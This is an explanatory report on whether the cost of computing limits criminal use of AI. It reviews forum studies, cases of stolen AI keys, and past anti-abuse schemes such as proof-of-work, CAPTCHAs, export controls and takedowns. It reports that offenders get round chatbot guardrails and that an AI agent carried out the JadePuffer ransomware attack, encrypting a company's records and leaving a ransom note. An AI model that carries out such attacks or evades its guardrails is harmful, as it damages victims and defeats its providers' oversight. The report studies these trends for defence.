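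The criminal chatbots are a better test of whether price was the obstacle, because some people got access to them. Hughes and colleagues found long threads of speculation and excited posts about what the chatbots would discuss, but no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used them to learn hacking or write working tools. Many reviewers said the chatbots weren't particularly useful.

Cost could still explain why forum members say so little about the most expensive uses. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents to run the day-to-day business of cybercrime, such as setting up servers or managing networks of hijacked computers. People who assume they can't afford agents may never try them, and so never mention the cost. But cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because setting up a server probably takes far fewer tokens than breaking into a company.

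### Limits that mattered more than cost

Hughes and colleagues do not rank the limits they describe, but their evidence supports a rough order. For hacking, the biggest limit is that offenders already have ready-made tools that work, followed by skill, guardrails and then cost. For fraud and small money-making schemes, the biggest limit is crowded markets, followed by the work that people still have to do themselves, then guardrails and cost.

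Much of the hacking on these forums relies on scripts written by other people, who sell them, or give them away once they have become less effective. A beginner with a free script that works has little reason to pay for AI, or even to spend time getting a free chatbot to write a new one.

Skilled programmers said AI saved them time, mostly on ordinary tasks they could already do. Beginners often couldn't tell which part of the code was broken or what to ask for. The same complaints continued in 2026, after many more people had started using Claude. A lower price would not help these beginners, though a better model might.

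Guardrails became a bigger obstacle for offenders from late 2024. Ways around them grew harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. This can also raise offenders' computing costs by pushing them towards offline models that need expensive hardware.

Others pay someone who has already solved the problem. In 2023 one group sold AI-generated nude images of women for $1 each. Ten seconds on a rented H100 would cost less than a cent at the October 2026 price, so compute was probably a very small part of the price. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of such images over time to measure how well guardrails work.

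Crowded markets are easiest to see among members who fill websites with AI-written articles for advertising income. Their revenues fell from 2024 onward, which they blamed on people using chatbots and Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites. Many responded by publishing more, which made the competition worse.

Human work also costs these publishers much more than compute. At GPT-4.1's price, generating a 1,000-word article costs about a cent. If a publisher whose time is worth $15 an hour spends ten minutes editing it, the editing costs $2.50, and free compute would save only the cent spent on generation.

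Romance scammers describe similar difficulties. Some say that potential victims now talk to chatbots instead, and that people have become more suspicious of automated messages. A few members therefore recommend using a real person and charging more. A typical complaint in 2026 came from someone who had finished a software project with AI's help but couldn't make any money from it.

Habit and pride also discourage offenders from using AI, though to a lesser extent. Many newcomers join a forum for company as well as knowledge, and don't want to learn from a chatbot. On programming forums, some members look down on AI-written code.

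### Where compute fits in the growth of a crime

Hughes and colleagues interpret these findings using a six-stage model from *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, which treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. The model describes what a new kind of crime needs to start and grow, and what eventually stops its growth. The last column of the table applies the model to compute.

| Stage | What it covers | Role of compute |
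|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Technology that makes the crime possible | Developers have already paid to train the models |
| Barriers to entry | Skills and resources a beginner needs | $20 a month for a chatbot, or about $300,000 for an eight-GPU server |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to turn an experiment into a business | Cheap text and images let one person run more accounts |
| Bottlenecks | Obstacles that slow growth | Usage limits, and token bills for agents |
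| Defenders | Why opponents fail to stop the crime | Bans and guardrails make working access more expensive |
| Saturation | Competition that finally limits growth | Cheap compute helps rivals too, so takings fall sooner |

The cost of compute limits offenders most when they have a method that works and want to use it on a larger scale. Most forum members had not got that far with AI. In the test *pV* > *k* + *c*, the main problem for beginners was a low chance of success (*p*), while people in crowded markets earned too little from each success (*V*). Reducing the cost of compute (*c*) solves neither problem.

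The model also helps explain why up-front costs can be a serious obstacle for criminals. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, describes offenders as running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". They can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new tools out of their profits. One forum member who sold fake romantic content bought a PC and then software as money came in. A reader of the blog post objected that renting servers now spares a new business most of its hardware costs.

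### Elite forums and the later stages of fraud

CrimeBB covers forums that are open to anyone, so it could miss more capable offenders. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) includes some elite forums that vet their members or admit them only by invitation. An AI search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers kept 163 of them, from 21 forums, and coded their themes by hand.

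Getting around guardrails made up 12.8 percent of the themes the researchers recorded, and doubts about AI's value made up 8.8 percent. Getting AI subscriptions for free made up only 2.8 percent. That figure probably understates interest in free AI, because the researchers left out threads that only listed free tools, sometimes as many as 500.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that open-weight models appealed to offenders mainly because they had fewer restrictions and offered more privacy, though cost may have played a part. Some members mocked the idea of running a model at home, saying it could never match a commercial one.

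A few people had run into the limits of their hardware. One asked how long it would take to train a model to write malicious software on a single gaming card. Another member estimated months to years, and said the result would only suit a narrow purpose. Someone else was building an automated phone-scam system on a rented server and asked how to make it reply faster without buying more computing power. This fits Puri's finding that a live scam call needs a fast processor even though it uses little compute in total.

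Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked for AI at each stage of fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, from February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. They grouped the communities by six stages: technical tools, stolen data, fraud techniques, false identities, attacks on banks, and laundering.

Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent, mentioned AI, and 682 of those came from the hacking community. The last two stages together had eight mentions, compared with the roughly 52 expected at the overall rate for all nine communities. AI first came up in the bank community 18 months after ChatGPT's release and in the laundering community after 27 months.

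The true numbers are probably higher, because the search terms did not include "AI" on its own or DeepSeek, the second most mentioned mainstream model in the threads that Dupont and colleagues studied. But these omissions don't easily explain why the later stages fell so far behind the hacking community, since the researchers used the same terms everywhere.

Compute cost is a poor explanation for that difference. Asking a chatbot about laundering costs no more than asking it about hacking, and a launderer mainly needs bank accounts and people willing to move money. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI is of little use at these stages, whether adoption is slow, or whether the people involved don't discuss it on a forum.

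### Signs of faster adoption

Security companies describe much faster change. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, examined 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, the company counted 38 posts about AI crime tools in December and 1,486 in February, 39 times as many. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser said that free versions had reduced the financial barrier to "virtually zero".

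The forum study also found a change from January 2026. But a count of posts is weak evidence of how many people buy the tools or whether the tools work. Kaiser described sellers who use automated Telegram accounts to market and distribute their products, so a few sellers could produce many posts. Hughes and colleagues saw more scams during the same period, usually involving fake access to Claude.

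The best-known case is JadePuffer, an attack that Sysdig calls the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent carried out more than 600 separate actions. It broke into one server, moved on to a company's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found and fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

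Clark concludes that people without the skill to carry out a ransomware attack can now do it for the cost of running an agent. Sysdig does not know how JadePuffer's operator got the model, but even at full price it may well have cost little to use. If each of the 600 actions used 100,000 tokens, including text the model reread, the total would be 60 million tokens, or about $12 at the average price AISI paid in its hacking tests.

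The case is weaker evidence that skill no longer matters. A person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the initial credentials, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. The agent failed to save the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a common example in programming guides, and the agent may have copied it from its training data. If so, any payment would have gone to a stranger. A more skilled operator might have caught both mistakes.

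Axios describes two other cases from the same summer. In one, a lone hacker used AI to carry out a cloud attack in 72 hours, when it would normally have taken weeks. In the other, a fraud aimed at Mexican financial organisations relied partly on malicious software written by AI.

Anthropic has published more cases than these companies, because it can examine how people use its own models. It studied 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that 560 of them, or 67 percent, used AI to write malicious software. About 7 percent used it to help them move between computers inside a network, a later and more complex part of an attack.

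Anthropic argues that dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they combine the steps of an attack, rather than in technical skill. This only partly conflicts with the forum study's view of skill, because combining the steps is itself a skill, and the 67 percent figure measures what people asked the model to do, not how well their software worked.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, none involved the stronger Fable and Mythos-class models. Price may be one reason, but Anthropic has also restricted access to Mythos models.

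### How offenders got their models

The table brings these cases together with those from earlier sections. The last two rows rely on what forum members said about themselves.

| Case | Access to the model | Who paid for the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 832 accounts banned for hacking, 2025–2026 | Accounts with Anthropic | Not reported |
| Stolen-card shop, romance-scam bot and false-identity service, 2025 | Hosted access to AI models, including Claude | Not reported |
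| Russia-linked spying on more than 20 organisations, 2026 | Accounts with Anthropic | Not reported |
| JadePuffer ransomware, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 72-hour cloud attack, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fraud against Mexican financial organisations, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 200,000 requests in two minutes, May 2026 | Hijacked cloud account | The victim |
| Resale service linked to a bill of nearly $1 million | Stolen keys | The victims |
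| Hacking tool tested on practice systems, June 2026 | Open AI server | The server's owner |
| Attempted hacking and mining campaign, summer 2026 | Decoy server with no model | Nobody |
| LameHug data stealer | Free allowance | The provider |
| Seller of fake romantic content, 2025 | Own PC and paid software | The offender |
| Developer of a phone-scam system, 2025 | Rented server | The offender |

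The fraud services in the second row come from a report by Anthropic (2025), and the spying case comes from *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

The table can't show which route is most common, because each investigator sees only some offenders. Anthropic sees people who use its models, and companies that run decoy servers see people who look for open servers. Neither sees an offender who runs a model on a home computer. This may be why the only example of someone using their own hardware comes from a forum post.

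An account with a provider doesn't prove that the offender paid for it. They could have used a stolen card, a free trial or a reseller. To find out how much cost matters, researchers would need to know what each offender paid and whether the offender would have gone ahead at the full price, but investigators rarely publish either.

### Why the forum and industry evidence differ

Security companies choose cases that seem important, whereas forum researchers sample ordinary conversations. Anthropic presents the cases in its 2026 report as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Anthropic also selected the 832 banned accounts for having enough detail for a thorough study, so people who sent a few clumsy requests before losing their accounts are less likely to appear. Martin notes that the 2026 report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so readers cannot tell how common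 such cases are.

Companies may also have reasons to make attacks sound impressive. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) argues that incentives lead people to describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, even when it is ordinary. For instance, a victim looks less careless if the attacker was clever.

The academic studies are not entirely independent. Ben Collier co-wrote the forum study, the paper on "sophisticated" attacks and the six-stage model. All three present cybercrime as a mostly routine business that borrows its technology, and a researcher who expects routine may be slower to notice a real change. Dupont and colleagues, a separate team, reached a similar conclusion from different data, which is a useful check.

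Forum posts are also imperfect evidence, because successful offenders may keep a profitable method to themselves and some posters are undercover investigators or security analysts. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had transformed hacking, they would expect people to be selling tools and guides on the forums, as happened with earlier methods. That is a good argument about small-time offenders, but a ransomware crew that earns millions has little reason to sell its methods to strangers.

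The studies also cover different periods. Dupont and colleagues cover the period up to July 2025 and Sundriyal and colleagues up to January 2026, so both end before most of the industry cases from 2026. Only the extension of the Cambridge study covers the first half of that year. It found many more people coding with AI, but still no major change in hacking.

The offenders best able to pay for AI agents are therefore the ones that forum studies are least likely to cover. If the chats of a crew operating in 2026 leaked, as Conti's did, they could show what the crew paid for AI and whether it ever gave up an attack because the compute was too expensive.

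## Attempts to deter abuse by making computation costly

In the 1990s, computer scientists proposed deterring junk email by requiring the sender's computer to do some computation for each message. An ordinary user would hardly notice the delay, but anyone sending millions of messages would need far more machines. Although the scheme was never widely used, it is the closest precedent for trying to make AI too expensive for criminals.

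### A price in computing time for every email

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed a way to deter junk email after one of them returned from a short holiday to find 241 messages waiting. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's computer would check the answer and discard the email if it was wrong. Dwork and Naor did not want to charge money because they thought a note to a friend should not cost as much as a stamp.

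The puzzle had to be fairly hard to solve but easy to check. Solving a thousand puzzles also had to take a thousand times as long as solving one. One of the suggested puzzles was to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, while finding it takes roughly a thousand or more for a prime of the suggested length.

In one of Dwork and Naor's examples, each email requires a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. A computer running all day could send 8,640 emails, so a spammer would need 116 computers to send a million a day. Under their proposal, people could exempt friends and mailing lists from the puzzles, and a central authority could sell approved bulk senders a shortcut.

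### Why hijacked computers defeated the idea

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They started with spammers who buy their own computers. Each machine cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and the spammer would want another $1 a day in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, a machine would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in $2. To keep spammers below that number, the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds for each email.

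But many spammers used other people's computers. One virus had infected perhaps a million machines in January 2004, and a spammer who controlled them would pay nothing for the computing. A puzzle could not make such spam unprofitable, but it could limit how much each machine sent. Spammers were sending about 47 billion emails a day. Reducing that to 1 percent of the volume of lawful email would require a puzzle that took 346 seconds per email, which would limit each of a million hijacked machines to 250 emails a day.

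The average computer sent about 60 lawful emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have spent almost six hours a day solving puzzles. Many people sent more than average. Laurie and Clayton used one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see how many of them the limits would affect.

| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
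|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Lawful customers over the daily limit | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Lawful customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The daily figure for spammers who buy computers takes into account that lawful senders' machines may be up to four times slower. The hourly limits affect more people because a spammer's computer can work all night, while many lawful users switch on their machines shortly before sending several emails at once.

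Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle could work only if lawful users needed thousands of times less computing than spammers could get, rather than four or eight times less. They warned designers of similar schemes to consider how much attackers could steal as well as how much they could spend, which applies directly to LLMjacking.

### Prices that depend on reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, replied that the puzzle need not be equally hard for everyone. In the simpler of their two designs, a new sender's computer works for 350 seconds on each of the first 14 emails, about 82 minutes in total. If none of them looks like spam, the time drops to 10 seconds per email. One email flagged as spam raises it to 350 again, so a spammer cannot keep the easier puzzle for long.

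*The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) simulated a similar scheme and found that sending an email took an average of 349 seconds of computing time for spam and 52 seconds for lawful email. The simulation assumed that a filter caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of lawful email. A filter that accurate would make the puzzle nearly unnecessary, because deleting everything it flagged would cut spam from 47 billion emails a day to 470 million, about 2 percent of the volume of lawful email. The puzzle still does less harm than deletion to people whose email is wrongly flagged, since they can keep sending if they do more computation.

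Liu suggested that proof-of-work had failed to spread partly because it does little good until most people use it. Microsoft's version, Penny Black, also relied on a central server that could have revealed who wrote to whom. *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a 2018 message to a cryptography mailing list, says that nobody ever implemented Liu and Camp's proposal.

AI companies can use reputation more easily, because each controls its own service and need not wait for others to join. Several already raise an account's usage limits as it builds a history of payments, and large cloud companies often restrict new customers' use of GPUs. These limits slow an offender who opens a new account. A thief who hijacks an established account inherits its good record, so the provider also has to react when the account's activity changes.

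### CAPTCHAs and the price of human labour

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often a distorted word, that people can solve more easily than software can. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight services that solve these puzzles for customers such as spammers. They also signed up as workers to see what the services paid.

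The services mostly relied on people. Wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to 75 cents or less in 2010, as employers turned from Eastern Europe to countries such as Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers paid as little as $1 per thousand. Software was cheap to run but had trouble competing. A program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30 percent of the puzzles would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand, and websites usually changed their puzzles well before then.

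A CAPTCHA therefore cost an attacker about a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues argued that even this small cost was useful, because some abuse earns so little. They cited an estimate that spam advertising medicines brought in a thousandth of a cent per message, so a spammer would have to send 100 messages from a new email account to recover the cost of the CAPTCHA. Websites could use CAPTCHAs to discourage the least profitable abuse and save more expensive checks for suspicious accounts.

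Google began sending codes to people's phones when a sign-up looked suspicious. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand on underground markets, then became hard to find at any price. They called this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that requiring a phone number, which is scarce, can be a much larger obstacle than a puzzle that someone will solve for almost nothing.

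The same is probably true of free AI accounts. The free allowance in the earlier example is worth 46 cents a day, so after about three minutes it would repay the cost of solving a CAPTCHA.

### Training thresholds and chip exports

Current measures raise costs for different groups. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations mainly affects the few developers that train very large models. If the extra obligations cost a developer $10 million a year, and it passed that cost on to 10 million subscribers, each subscriber, criminal or not, would pay another dollar a year. The obligations may still hinder offenders if they lead to better guardrails, but not by making compute more expensive.

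US export rules raise costs for companies that cannot freely buy advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, even if the chips will be used elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this requirement in May 2026. Confirmation had become urgent because, Quartz (2026) reported, Chinese companies might have obtained restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

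The rules have changed several times. A January 2025 rule was meant to keep advanced AI "out of the hands of malicious actors", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but in May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on selling some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. If exporters met strict conditions, officials would now consider their applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

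A company can also rent a chip in another country instead of importing it. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These measures do little to raise a fraudster's costs. Puri notes that the V100 and the M2 Ultra, which could run most of the simulated campaigns, are free of export controls. Offenders outside the targeted countries can still rent stronger chips. The November rule may even have made renting slightly cheaper for them, since Ornn saw a small dip in rents after it took effect.

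The rules could do more to limit criminal use by slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek make some of the strongest open-weight models. If they released new ones later, offenders would have to wait longer for a strong model they could run without a provider's controls, and lawful users of those models would have to wait longer too.

### Identity checks for people who rent chips

The January 2026 export policy also includes identity checks. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must describe how the buyer will check its customers and must list any planned remote users in several countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba. These checks are meant to keep out military and weapons users, so they may not catch someone renting a server to write scam emails.

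In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. The check might take a lawful customer a few minutes, and only once. An offender would need a false identity or someone else's account.

Identities for social media profiles cost $70 to $100 each in the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied. An identity that could pass a cloud company's check might cost more. At $100, it would add only about a tenth to the $1,050 cost of renting an eight-GPU server for a weekend.

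Identity checks become more expensive for offenders when the provider also bans accounts. The 24-hour job in the earlier example used up about a dozen accounts. A new identity for each would cost $840 to $1,200, on top of roughly $2,500 for the server. A thief using a hijacked account avoids this expense, because the real owner has already passed the check.

### Spending caps and cancelled keys

Many AI providers do not limit how many tokens an account can use. Unit 42 explains that this avoids interrupting customers whose needs are hard to predict, but that a victim may not notice a theft until a large bill arrives. It recommends spending limits, alerts for unusual use and keys that expire quickly.

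A provider could set a spending cap by default and let customers raise it. Suppose a company normally spends $3,000 a month and has a cap of $6,000. The cap would protect the company from a $1 million bill, but it would do less to stop a single intruder, who could still use up to $6,000 worth of AI, enough for 14 of the $425 network attacks.

A cap would hurt resellers more. The reseller in the earlier example, with 900 customers, needs $45,000 worth of access a month. It would have to take over at least eight capped accounts every month, when one uncapped account might have been enough. The main drawback for lawful customers is that their service might stop during an unusually busy month.

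Spending caps work only if attackers cannot remove them. Unit 42 warns that attackers with privileged developer accounts can lift billing limits, turn off alerts and create new keys, so a provider would need to require separate approval for such changes.

Automatic revocation limits losses by cancelling a key soon after it leaks. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, searches public files for exposed keys and notifies the companies that issued them. Some companies, including Anthropic, then cancel the keys automatically. If a thief spends $100,000 a day, cancelling the key after an hour limits the loss to about $4,200. If the key worked for 3.4 days, the earlier rough estimate for a leaked key, the loss would be $340,000.

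The owner has to replace the cancelled key, and any software that depends on it may stop working until then. This disruption is minor compared with the possible bill. But automatic searches miss keys that thieves steal privately.

### Account bans and guardrails

A provider that bans offenders also has to avoid banning lawful users. Suppose it has 10 million users, 1,000 of them offenders, and its detector flags 90 percent of the offenders and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The detector would flag 900 offenders and about 10,000 lawful users. Staff could review the cases before banning anyone, but that would be slower and more expensive.

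Guardrails also take up an offender's time, even when there is a way around them. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence on the forums that guardrails had helped stop new forms of harm from growing. If an offender has to spend two hours every week finding a new workaround, and that time is worth $15 an hour, the cost is $1,560 a year, several times the price of a basic chatbot subscription.

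A ransomware crew could pay someone to find ways around a model's guardrails, and sellers of workarounds can spread the cost over many customers. Guardrails also inconvenience lawful users when a model refuses a harmless request. Hughes and colleagues did not estimate how much crime guardrails prevent, so that benefit is hard to compare with the inconvenience to lawful users.

### How long takedowns last

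Police can make crime more expensive by shutting down the services criminals rent. The best evidence comes from booters, websites that sell unlimited denial-of-service attacks for about $20 a month. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 of these sites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of internet traffic and found that attacks fell only temporarily. One service soon resumed under a new web address.

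A larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using several independent sets of attack records and the booters' own published totals. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent for at most about six weeks. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, with little measurable effect.

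If attacks fall by 20 to 40 percent for six weeks, the year's total falls by between 2 and 5 percent. This estimate may be too high, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures.

Still, 23 of the 48 booters in the first round never returned. The rest typically came back within a day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Vu and colleagues also found that forum users had become more worried about arrest. In an earlier campaign, from December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that booter attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

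Like booters, AI resellers sell cheap subscriptions through websites that are easy to replace, and they can depend on a few suppliers. Ten services received 97 percent of the API requests that reached the seized booters' addresses. Removing such a supplier could therefore affect many smaller sellers, at least until they found another.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing its guardrails and selling access to others. Some buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

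Microsoft said that the case had disrupted the group and led suspected members to blame one another, including in emails to its lawyers. Its announcement included no figures for stolen access before and after the seizure, so the effect can't be compared in size or duration with the fall after the booter seizures. Google and Unit 42 were still reporting bills of around $1 million in 2026, so the wider trade had continued.

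### What compute controls could still achieve

The best argument for compute controls is that large operations need many processors for a long time, which makes them easier to notice. US officials have cited threats from "both AI training and inference at scale", according to Puri. A limit on large users could stop a group from running thousands of AI agents at once, though it might not stop a single scammer, who can commit many frauds with a home computer.

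Controls also create records that can help investigators. The investigation that led to one booter operator's arrest in 2018 began with his account at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. That account was linked to his Google account. A cloud company that had checked its customers could provide similar leads, but someone using a gaming card at home would leave no such record.

Higher prices can also buy time for defenders. If the price of a given level of AI ability falls 13-fold a year, then multiplying today's price by *m* delays the day when an attack becomes affordable by

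12 × ln *m* / ln 13 months

Doubling the price of computation delays attackers by a little over three months, and raising it tenfold delays them by about eleven. Defenders could use the strongest models to find and fix flaws during that time. The delay would help most against attacks that are only slightly too expensive today, because attackers can already afford the cheaper ones.

The main objection is that lawful users would pay for most of that delay. If prices doubled, a company that spends $1 million a year on compute would pay another $1 million, while a fraudster who spends $300 on tailored emails would pay another $300 and, under the earlier assumptions, still make a profit. Limits on the amount of compute have the same problem, because many ordinary jobs need as much as a phishing campaign does. Puri adds that export controls strict enough to stop such campaigns could hurt chip makers,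 strain international relations and hinder research.

If computing became more expensive, someone using a stolen account would pay nothing extra and would have more to gain from stealing. A thief who could earn 55 cents an hour by renting out a stolen H100 at a discount would earn $1.10 if the market price doubled.
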